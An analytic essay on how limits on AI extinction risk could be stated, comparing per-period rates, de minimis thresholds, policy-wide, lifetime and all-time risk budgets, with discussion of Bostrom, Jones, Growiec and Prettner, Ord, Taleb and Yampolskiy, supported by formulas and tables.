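The company fails the test if it reports weekly but passes if it reports daily, even though its risk is the same. If it reported hourly, it would pass even with a 50% yearly risk, which is 0.8 in 10,000 per hour.

Measuring risk over shorter periods can get a company under a fixed threshold, but not under a limit stated as a rate. If the law allows 1% a year, then it allows 0.084% a month and 0.0028% a day, and a company that exceeds the limit in one unit exceeds it in all of them. Critics of period limits are right that the choice of a year over a month is arbitrary, but for a rate this is as harmless as choosing between miles and kilometres to state a speed limit.

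The equivalence holds exactly only when the risk is spread evenly. If a company launches two models a year, each with a 0.4% risk on the day of launch, it stays within a yearly limit of 1% but breaks a monthly limit of 0.084% twice. When risk is concentrated at launches like this, scaling the limit down to a shorter period makes the rule stricter, whereas keeping the same limit for a shorter period makes it looser. Limiting the rate of risk also doesn't restrict how long the risk continues, so the total risk can keep growing.

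### Chances too small to count

Such a fixed threshold is called *de minimis*, from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The idea has a long history in the theory of gambling. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people treat very small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived the proposal in 2019 and named it after Bernoulli. Later in the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He took it from mortality tables, where it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which such men evidently did not worry about.

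A threshold is attractive because it blocks some absurd conclusions. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger offers to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for a little money. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you judge the offer by its expected value, you ought to pay, because even a tiny chance of so large a reward outweighs the money. Another philosopher, Nicholas J. J. Smith, has defended ignoring such chances. He argues that rational choice can't require infinite precision, so for any decision there must be some probability small enough to ignore.

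Ignoring small risks becomes a problem when they are repeated. Someone who ignores every chance below 1 in 10,000, and takes 10,000 independent chances just under that size, faces a 63% chance that at least one of them happens. Buffon's own figure was a risk per day, and 10,000 days is about 27 years. A man of 56 can reasonably not fear dying tonight and still have good reason to make a will.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, turn this into a dilemma. They first show that no single threshold works in every context. In a population of 10^20 people, a lifetime risk of one in a trillion would be expected to kill a hundred million, yet the philosopher Martin Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that such a risk is negligible. The threshold therefore has to depend on the context, and somebody must decide how wide that context is.

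Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In a village of 100 people, the chance that anyone dies is just under 1 in 10,000, so the village can ignore it. A country of ten million people has 100,000 such villages, and if each of them ignores the risk, about ten people will die. When every village follows the principle that very unlikely harms can be ignored, the country ends up ignoring deaths that are almost certain.

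If regulators apply the threshold to the whole country instead, they must also take into account every other chemical that they or their successors will approve. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no real person could do this. Ignoring small risks was appealing in practice mainly because it saved effort, but applying the threshold this way takes more effort than following almost any other rule.

The same problem arises in environmental regulation. A National Academies discussion of drinking water notes that people would hardly be reassured to learn that no single chemical carries a yearly cancer risk above one in ten million if there are hundreds of such chemicals. Three hundred chemicals at that level would cause about 10,000 cancers a year in the United States. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* says this kind of aggregation has not received enough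 attention. A yearly limit protects people from this combined risk only if it covers all the chemicals together.

AI risks can be divided in the same way. Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if people describe outcomes in enough detail, every outcome has a negligible probability. Assessors could list 200 ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, and dismiss them one by one even though the total risk was 1%.

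Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection, which applies even to a risk taken only once. In their example, two paints for a playground are alike except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. A rule that completely ignores the risk treats the paints as equally good, which they clearly aren't. Kosonen discusses a version of the rule that handles this case by using the ignored risk to break ties. But if the safer paint costs a penny more, there is no tie, and this version picks the riskier paint.

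One of several defences is that the de minimis principle is a useful way to handle risk in practice (Aven and Seif, 2022, *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*). In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied by restating the dilemma. The practical defence has some force, since no analyst can study every one-in-a-billion possibility. But it supports a rule about which risks to examine first, and an analyst who uses such a rule still needs a rough total for the risks it leaves out.

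Martin Smith (2022, not the Smith mentioned above), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, considers how abnormal an event would be instead of how probable it is. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. Winning a lottery is improbable but needs no such explanation, while the simultaneous failure of three sound brakes does. Abnormality doesn't accumulate as probability does, because "at least one of these abnormal events happens" is only as abnormal as the least abnormal event on the list. That makes the theory consistent under repetition, but it also creates a serious drawback. If each of 10,000 failures would be abnormal, then "at least one failure" would be abnormal too, even when its probability is 63%. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis principle?*, also reject the theory, mainly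 because it still relies on a threshold.

According to Cibinel (2023), letting the threshold vary with the situation also doesn't help. Any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either still lets tiny chances of huge payoffs dominate or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Should the threshold apply to whole policies?

As Kosonen explains it, Monton and Nicholas Smith reply to the repetition problem that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together, and should not ignore a risk if its total over all those choices is above the threshold. On this view, a driver is choosing whether to wear a seat belt in general, and may not dismiss the risk of a single trip, because the risk adds up to about 1% over a lifetime of driving.

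Judging a series of risks as a whole can make people less cautious. The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. Over a hundred bets, the chance of losing money is only about 1 in 2,300, because the wins make up for the losses. But nothing makes up for an existential catastrophe. If each bet also carried a 1% chance of ruin, taking all hundred would be far worse than taking one, so for this kind of risk the policy matters more than the single act.

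The policy view may also forbid too much. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, the philosopher Lazar considers the belief that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Most people who hold this belief would still accept a small enough risk of death in a single choice to spare many people a headache. If the risk is one in a million and society faces a million such choices, there is a 63% chance that someone dies. Lazar asks whether running these repeated risks might still be permissible. Many people would agree that it is, as long as the cause is something like ordinary road travel. Anyone who agrees can't hold that a policy is wrong just because its total risk is high. They have to consider the policy's benefits, as in the model with g and r.

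The risk of a policy also depends on whose choices it includes. Suppose 10,000 teams each modify a powerful AI model that anyone can download, and each modification has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. A team that judges only its own policy faces a risk at Buffon's threshold, while a government responsible for all the teams faces a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

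Kosonen describes the reverse case. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with only a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. But if the operators all ignore tiny chances, each sees a small downside to firing and no benefit, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Kosonen, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, calls this an Each-We Dilemma, because the operators each do well by the theory's standards but do terribly as a group.

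The obvious fix is for each operator to consider what the whole group can achieve, either by agreeing on a much lower threshold or by pooling all their choices as if one person faced them in turn. Kosonen applies this idea to spending on AI safety. A $10,000 donation might cut the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by 1 in 10 billion, which a single donor could dismiss. A hundred thousand such donations come to $1 billion and might cut it by 1 in 100,000. Kosonen considers that too large to ignore, although it is still below Buffon's threshold. The estimate assumes a conservative 0.1% risk of catastrophe. With the 5% risk that Kosonen also cites from a survey of experts, the same $1 billion would cut the risk by 1 in 2,000.

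But the repair requires deciding who is in the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes children, animals, AI systems or intelligent aliens, and what to do when nobody knows how many others face a similar choice. If the group is large, an operator's duty to fire may depend on what is happening in a distant galaxy. If it is small, the dilemma recurs between members and outsiders. For instance, a group of only people now alive can end up in an Each-We Dilemma with future generations.

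An individual team doesn't have to consider the total risk, which it doesn't control. If it counts its own 1 in 10,000 risk in full and multiplies that by the loss of humanity's future, the result will almost certainly outweigh the benefit of the modification. Without a threshold for ignoring small risks, the boundaries of the group matter less, because 10,000 small risks, each counted in full, all remain in the total. But counting every risk brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging, which is serious for decision theory. It is minor for AI policy at the rates forecasters give, since a risk of 1% a year passes 1 in 10,000 in less than four days.

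For a regulator who still prefers a threshold, the harder question is how long the policy lasts. A limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000 over ten years, or about one in a million over a century. If the policy has no end date, no constant yearly risk above zero can stay within the limit. If the policy lasts a year and the government renews it every January, each renewal can be treated as a new policy with a small total risk, so the threshold again limits only the risk in each period.

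A driver has a natural answer, since nobody drives for much more than sixty or seventy years, and a driver can decide today to wear a seat belt on all later trips. Monton and Smith rely on this, and Kosonen notes that their approach assumes a rational person can commit to future choices. Governments and companies are much worse at binding themselves this way. A parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one passed, and Anthropic promised to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its competitors did, but later abandoned that promise.

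A policy can at least include the conditions for ending it. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recommends regulation that adjusts over time as regulators learn. For AI, that could mean a fixed expiry date or a duty to stop after a specified warning sign. Anyone assessing such a policy should estimate how likely later officials are to stop when the conditions call for it. They should not compound today's rate of risk over the policy's full length, because that would count risk that is never run if the policy ends early. The people who write the policy can make later officials more likely to stop, but cannot guarantee that they will.

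## Should the limit apply to a human lifetime?

A human life has a fixed length, unlike most policies. The person who bears a risk in one year also enjoys the benefits in the next, so it makes sense to ask whether the whole arrangement is good for them. A month is too short to judge that, and nobody lives for ten thousand years. Over a lifetime, a government can try to justify the total risk to the person who bears it.

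American regulators already measure some risks over a lifetime. The Environmental Protection Agency aims to clean up toxic waste sites until the most exposed person's lifetime risk of dying from carcinogens there is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The Food and Drug Administration has traditionally used 1 in a million for some carcinogens in food.

### What a 1% lifetime limit permits

A limit of 1% over an 80-year life allows a constant risk of 0.013% a year, or about 1 in 8,000. This lifetime limit is a hundred times laxer than the top of the EPA's range, but much stricter than any limit in the AI proposals. At the AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month, one company would reach a newborn's lifetime limit in a month, and three companies would reach it in ten days. Even the Stern Review's 0.1% a year comes to 7.7% over 80 years.

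But the limit starts over with each lifetime. People born 80 years from now can be exposed to another 1% risk, as can those born 80 years after them. Over 100 successive lifetimes, or 8,000 years, the cumulative risk reaches 63%, although nobody faces more than 1% in their lifetime.

Real generations overlap, so if a government applied the limit to separate 80-year blocks, some people could face more risk than the limit allows. If one block ended in 2109 and the next started in 2110, the government could allow a 1% risk in each of those two years, and a child born in 2100 would face almost 2% by the age of ten. To protect everyone, the limit has to apply to every 80-year period, whenever it starts. A single launch in 2030 with a 1% risk would then use up the limit for every baby born that year, and the world could take no further risk until 2110.

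The length of a human lifetime could also change. If AI ended ageing and people lived for 1,400 years on average, a 1% lifetime limit would allow a risk of only 0.0007% a year, which is about 17 times stricter than the yearly limit for today's lifespans.

### What each person could object to

Contractualism is the moral theory that best fits a lifetime limit. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Each objection must come from a single individual, so different people's small complaints, like Lazar's headaches, never add up to a grave one.

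Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. The philosopher Johann Frick argues for comparing people's prospects before the outcome is known. In one of his examples, a million children will die of a virus unless they get one of two vaccines. The first would save them all but leave each with a paralysed limb. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick thinks we may choose the second because it offers every child a better prospect, even though about a thousand of them will die. Critics who compare outcomes instead reply that each of those thousand children dies so that others can keep the use of a limb.

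If we judge prospects, risk adds up within a life but not across lives. A person can complain that 80 small yearly risks gave them a 1% lifetime risk, but nobody can complain about the 63% risk that builds up across many lives, because no one person faces it. If we judge outcomes, repetition across lives matters too, since it makes it more likely that somebody will have a complaint about being killed.

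In *Against 'Individual Risk'* (2005), the legal scholar Matthew Adler criticised regulators for relying at all on individual risk, the extra chance of death that a hazard imposes on one particular person. Population risk is the number of deaths the hazard causes. Suppose a waste dump gives each of 100 neighbours a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, while a food additive gives 300 million people a 1 in a million chance. The individual risk from the dump is a hundred times higher, but the additive will kill about 300 people and the dump will probably kill nobody. Adler concludes that regulators should use population risk, or some other measure that accounts for how many people are exposed.

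For AI, a 1% lifetime risk to eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. Over 100 lifetimes, that rises to about five billion if the population stays the same size. Population risk therefore keeps growing across generations, while a lifetime limit starts over with each one. Adler also wants regulators to treat risk as a degree of belief based on evidence rather than as a frequency, and there is little alternative for an event that can happen only once.

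### Has anyone been wronged?

Suppose every generation stays within its 1%, and the catastrophe comes in the sixtieth lifetime. One answer is that nobody has been wronged. The people who died had faced a 1% risk, like everyone before them, and had received benefits that made it worthwhile. The generations that would have followed never existed, so they have no complaint. Even the sixtieth generation might owe its existence to AI, because a technology that changes how people live also changes who meets whom and which children are born. (Parfit called this the non-identity problem.)

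The other answer is that the sixtieth generation may have had no real choice. If its ancestors built an economy that could not run without AI, it inherited the danger along with the benefits, and giving up AI might have caused a famine. It can then complain that its ancestors left it in that position, even though its risk was no higher than theirs.

The second answer seems right when earlier generations made stopping much harder, and weak when they didn't. In both cases, though, the complaint isn't about the 63% total. Anyone who thinks the sequence is wrong *because* the total is so high needs a different reason, such as the loss of everything humanity might have gone on to do. A lifetime limit can't account for that loss, since it measures only what happens to each person.

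### Bostrom's case for existing people

A lifetime standard can also support taking far more risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine lowers everyone's yearly chance of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and holds it there. People then live for another 1,400 years on average. If it goes wrong, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of that, launching raises life expectancy if

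(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1%. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life. The condition becomes

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If AI added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the threshold would fall to 33.3%, or 66.7% if life also became twice as good.

These are break-even points. At a 96% risk, life expectancy rises from 40 years to 56, but everybody dies immediately in 96 cases out of 100.

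Nor does beating the status quo make it best to launch today. If safety research is making AI less dangerous, people may do better to wait. Bostrom assumes that the launch risk starts at p and falls at a steady rate s. The wait that gives existing people the most years of life is

t = (1/s) × ln[p × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if that comes out negative. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of itself each year, the answer is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is down to 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and since they would have had an 81% chance of a successful launch, the delay costs about as much as it gains.

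A 1% limit would require waiting 37 years for the risk to fall, and about 60% of the people now alive would die in that time. In this model, life expectancy is 700 years if the launch is immediate, about 910 after a 9.4-year wait, and about 570 if everyone waits for the risk to reach 1%. So for existing people, the 1% limit is worse than launching immediately with a 50% risk of extinction.

The result depends on what else people care about. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best waiting time under several assumptions:

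| What the model counts | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year | Starts at 80%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 8 months | No wait | 14 years |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 27 years |
| The same, with mild risk aversion | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

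Discounting makes people more cautious here because most of the reward is centuries away, while the risk of dying at launch is near. The risk aversion in the last row is mild. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Someone with the risk aversion in the last row would also refuse a fair coin but would accept once the chance of winning reached 60%, while many people would want much better odds.

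### Wealth or longer lives?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones instead weighs the risk against economic gains. In the first of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction for as long as people choose to run it. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and studies of how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss worth about 6% of a year's consumption, in exchange for a 10% gain.

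As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and being alive matters relatively more. They should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

With these numbers, that means stopping when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally good, and people should run the AI for 40 years. This carries a total extinction risk of 33% and makes them 55 times richer if they survive. If risk aversion is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the loss in the first year would be 12%.

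Jones's second model has a single extinction risk at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, lifespan doubled | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
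| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can do only so much good. Doubling the lifespan justifies a much larger one. As Jones puts it, longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk, and an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as quickly as an extra million dollars. The case for accepting a large AI risk therefore depends mostly on the medical advances AI might bring. If ageing turns out to be very hard to cure, or if narrower AI can cure it without the danger, most of the case disappears.

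### A danger that never ends

Bostrom's main models and Jones's second model have one dangerous moment, but AI could also be a state hazard, a risk that continues year after year. For someone who cares only about living longer, it makes no difference whether death comes from AI or from a heart attack, so the two yearly risks can be added together. In Bostrom's example, the yearly death rate falls from 2.5% to 0.07%, so people would still live longer on average if AI carried an extinction risk of up to 2.4% a year. At 1% a year, their life expectancy would more than double, from 40 years to 93, but humanity would last only about a century on average.

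Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find far less room for an ongoing hazard, at least on their preferred assumptions. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's consumption, with later welfare discounted by 3% a year. AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, but brings an extinction hazard that increases as the economy grows and then levels off. These are the highest levels the planner would accept:

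| Risk aversion | Highest yearly hazard | Risk over 80 years at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.65% | 73% |
| 1.5 (preferred) | 0.0088% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.000036% | 0.003% |

The preferred answer falls just inside a 1% lifetime limit. With the same settings, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If the hazard kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of consumption instead of levelling off, the planner would never accept it.

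This is much stricter than Jones, who tolerates a one-off risk of 4.9% even at a higher risk aversion of 2, mostly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on being alive. They set the value of life to zero at a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. For an American, subsistence would then be about a dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5, compared with six in Jones's model. If the same calculation used Jones's six, the planner would accept a one-off risk of about 16%, or an ongoing hazard of about 0.5% a year, which adds up to a third over 80 years. So the agreement with a 1% lifetime limit is largely a coincidence that results from the very low subsistence level.

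Their argument for spending more on safety is more robust. A planner with a risk aversion of 1 accepts large risks, but would still be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient consents to treatment, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people to consent to superintelligence, and they would not all give the same answer. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

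Suppose launching an AI carries a 30% risk of killing everyone immediately, but would otherwise add 20 years to everyone's life. The life expectancy of a man with five years left would rise to 17.5 years, while that of a woman with 60 years left would fall to 56. A contractualist who compares only the size of their complaints would side with the man, because he loses 12.5 expected years if nobody launches and she loses only four if somebody does. Many people would still say that he has no right to have others gamble with her life for his benefit, just as a patient who needs a kidney has no right to take one from somebody else. On that view, a gain in average life expectancy, however large, isn't enough to justify the launch.

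The objection also applies to waiting, because nobody asked the man whether he would accept a ban on the technology that might save him. If both launching and waiting need everyone's consent, neither is permissible. Lack of consent is therefore more relevant to who should decide, such as an elected government instead of a company, than to how much risk is acceptable. It matters who decides, because *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and chief executives, who may be unusually willing to take risks.

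Bostrom leaves future people out of his analysis and says that it doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* nevertheless treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Jones includes future generations but discounts their welfare. When the discount falls to zero and AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable extinction risk also falls to zero.

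People alive now also care about future people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom's paper already addresses part of this objection. Old people might accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people might want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents, and the two could roughly cancel out. This argument works for relatives who are already alive, but if someone wants there to be people in 300 years, no grandparent has an opposite wish to balance that.

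The formula also doesn't distinguish between many deaths and the death of everyone. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. The formula therefore gives the same result for a 96% chance that everyone dies as for a launch that is certain to kill a random 96% of people while the rest live for 1,400 years, because each person's prospects are identical in the two cases. Jones concedes the same point about a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population, and says that treating the two differently could justify more caution.

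Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for doing so. A population can replace individuals by having children but cannot recover from extinction. If a tenth of the population dies in every generation and the survivors have enough children, there will be as many people after 50 generations as at the start. If every generation instead faces a 10% chance that everyone dies, the chance that anyone is left after 50 generations is about 0.5%.

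## Can a limit hold for all time?

A lifetime limit resets with every generation, so the total risk can keep growing. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord instead proposes that humanity set "a strict risk budget over our entire future" and treat it as a non-renewable resource. Every century uses up some of the budget, so people should reduce this century's risk to a very low level and then keep lowering it.

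Ord calls the goal *existential security*, meaning that existential risk is low and stays low. It doesn't require zero risk, which Ord thinks is impossible and could be harmful to pursue. But a low, constant risk isn't enough, because at 1% a century humanity would last only another 10,000 years on average, 5% of the time it has already existed. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, they would have a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

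### Adding up endless risks

It may seem odd that infinitely many risks can leave a 90% chance of survival. The cumulative hazard H shows how this works. The chance of survival is e^(−H), which stays above zero as long as H is finite. A period with risk r adds −ln(1 − r) to H. That is always at least r, and no more than 1.4 times r when r is 50% or less. So if no single period risk is 100%, H is finite exactly when the period risks have a finite sum:

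chance of surviving for ever > 0 if and only if r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + … is finite

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies this condition to anything that can be lost only once, from a civilisation to the data on a hard drive.

If the risk is 1% in every century, the sum of the risks grows without limit and the chance of catastrophe approaches certainty. That chance is 63% after 100 centuries and 99.996% after 1,000.

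If the risk is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the sum 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … never exceeds 2%. The exact total risk for all time is 1.99%. Half of that comes in the first century and hardly any after the tenth.

Now suppose the risk is 1% divided by the number of the century, so 1% in the first, 0.5% in the second, 0.33% in the third and so on. This risk also falls towards zero, but too slowly to keep the sum of the risks below any limit. The third and fourth centuries together add more than half a percentage point to the sum, as do the next four, the next eight, the next sixteen and so on. A catastrophe is therefore certain eventually. But each extra half point takes twice as long as the one before, and humanity would still have an 87% chance of surviving the first million centuries.

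| Risk per century | Total after 100 centuries | After 10,000 | After 1 million | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | 63.4% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1%, cut by a tenth each century | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1%, halved each century | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the century | 5.1% | 9.3% | 13.4% | 100% |
| One in a billion every century | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100% |

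For risks that fall by a constant fraction, Eubanks calculates how many periods at the starting risk would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. The answer is two centuries if the risk halves each century, and ten if it falls by a tenth. Ord's 90% is therefore the chance of surviving ten centuries at a 1% risk per century.

The total risk could stay finite if people learned quickly enough how to reduce it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety knowledge as a stock that reduces every later hazard. Each addition of ln 2, or about 0.69 units, halves them all. A society that added this much every century would halve its risk every century, so steady research would keep the total finite. But if discoveries became harder to make, so that knowledge grew only with the logarithm of time, the hazard in century n would be 1/n of the original. The sum of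 the hazards would then grow without limit, and the probability of catastrophe would again approach certainty. The model was built for a short transition to very capable AI, so applying it over centuries is speculative. It also assumes that knowledge reduces every hazard, and the sum would be infinite if there were even one small hazard that knowledge could not reduce.

### What "for ever" hides

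The last column of the table can be badly misleading over any span that matters. If each century's risk is 1% divided by the number of the century, catastrophe is eventually certain, but the chance doesn't reach 50% for about 7 × 10^29 centuries. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10^8 centuries old. A constant risk of one in a billion per century also fails the convergence test, while a 1% risk that halves each century passes. Yet over a hundred million years, catastrophe is about twenty times less likely under the constant risk.

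Even if the risks add up to a finite sum, the total chance of catastrophe can still be high. If the risk is 50% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total chance is 71%, with nearly all of it in the first few centuries.

A tiny change in how fast the risk declines can determine whether humanity has any chance of surviving for ever. If the risk in century n is 1% divided by n, that chance is zero. If the risk is 1% divided by n^1.01, the risks add up to a finite sum and the chance is 37%. After a hundred million years, though, the cumulative risk is 13.4% in the first case and 12.6% in the second. People could hardly tell the two cases apart from that much experience, and no government can control what happens afterwards.

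Uncertainty about the rate makes an all-time limit even harder to meet. When people are unsure of a constant rate, the chance of survival falls more slowly, but Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that if they know the rate is above some minimum, however small, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially again. Humanity can last forever only if the yearly risks have a finite sum, so its all-time chance of survival can't exceed the probability that the sum is finite. Anyone who claims that humanity is within a 10% limit on all-time risk must therefore be at least 90% sure that the sum is finite.

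### Taleb on ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), the essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb and his colleagues argue that repeated exposure to ruin is never sustainable. The paper tries to define which risks call for precaution regardless of the sacrifice, using genetically modified organisms and nuclear energy as test cases. A gambler who loses everything can't return to the game. They argue that a society that keeps taking tiny "one-off" risks of ruin will likewise be ruined eventually, with probability 1, and that whatever made the first risk seem reasonable will make the next one seem reasonable too. They conclude that wherever there is a genuine risk of total ruin, people should treat that ruin as inevitable.

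This is right if the risk stays at one in 10,000 each time and the society never stops taking it. But if the risk starts there and halves each time, the total never exceeds 0.02%. If the society stops after ten risks of one in 10,000, the total is about 0.1%. The ruin argument therefore applies to an endless policy with a fixed minimum risk, but not to every small risk. Its proponents also make an exception for risks that are practically zero, such as the natural variations that Earth has survived for three billion years. To apply that exception, somebody has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which is the same difficulty as with de minimis thresholds.

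*The Precautionary Principle* adds that the harm from ruin is infinite because it lasts for ever, so any chance of ruin outweighs every finite benefit. But refusing a technology can also carry some chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid or a pandemic that the technology would have stopped. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either. The argument also implies that a 1% chance of ruin is no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance.

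### Yampolskiy on perpetual safety

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar case about AI. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), he writes that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to keep the number at zero. He considers this unachievable because every security system eventually fails. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compares controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion. He says developers may succeed with several generations of models, but "you cannot do it indefinitely", because the systems keep improving and eventually modify themselves.

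The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong, because the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but no known law sets a minimum rate at which AI must cause catastrophes. Eubanks shows how something could last for ever even though all its parts are unreliable. For example, data might be stored on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year. Every year the owner adds one more drive in a separate place and replaces any that have failed. The data disappear only if all the drives fail in the same year, which has a chance of 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Although drives keep failing, the data have a 29% chance of lasting for ever, or 89% if each drive has only a 10% chance of failing each year.

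But the drives have to fail independently. Eubanks points out that any constant chance of losing them all at once, such as from a giant comet hitting the planet, brings the chance of lasting forever back to zero. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the 89% falls to at most 33% after a thousand years and 0.004% after ten thousand. AI safeguards that share a flaw can also all fail at once.

Yampolskiy offers reasons to expect that the yearly risk will never fall below some minimum, or will even rise. He argues that the gap between human and artificial intelligence will become too wide, and that defenders have to protect an unlimited number of weak points while an attacker needs only one. Eubanks gives this some support. A civilisation that can't make independent copies of itself has to survive by getting better and better at predicting dangers. Eubanks finds that if the civilisation can modify itself,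 this strategy runs into a problem related to Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop.

These reasons for doubt are serious if the world keeps building more capable AI without end. They are weaker if development stops at some level, or if trustworthy AI takes over much of the defence. Yampolskiy himself prefers not to build general superintelligence at all.

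### If every policy ends in catastrophe

The most serious objection to an all-time limit is that a catastrophe may be inevitable. According to *Empirical constraints on vacuum decay in the stringy landscape* (2007), string theory implies that the present state of empty space must eventually decay into one that can't support life. Predicted lifetimes typically range from the current age of the universe to about 10^460 years. If this is right, the all-time risk is 100% under every policy, so no one can use it to choose between a careful policy and a reckless one.

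A danger that is the same under every policy multiplies each policy's chance of survival by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is safer up to any given date. Ord's budget also allows for an "external insurmountable limit", such as the death of the last stars. If the future has an end, the yearly risk doesn't have to keep falling to keep the total low. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only 1% over a trillion years.

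The objection is harder to answer when policies lead to different permanent levels of risk. Suppose policy A carries a 5% risk of catastrophe in the first century and 0.01% in every later century, while policy B carries 0.1% in every century.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over 1 century | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Risk over 57 centuries | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Risk over 1,000 centuries | 14.0% | 63.2% |
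| Risk over all time | 100% | 100% |
| Average survival | About 9,500 centuries | About 1,000 centuries |

Over all time, policies A and B tie. B does better over horizons shorter than about 57 centuries, and A does better over longer finite ones.

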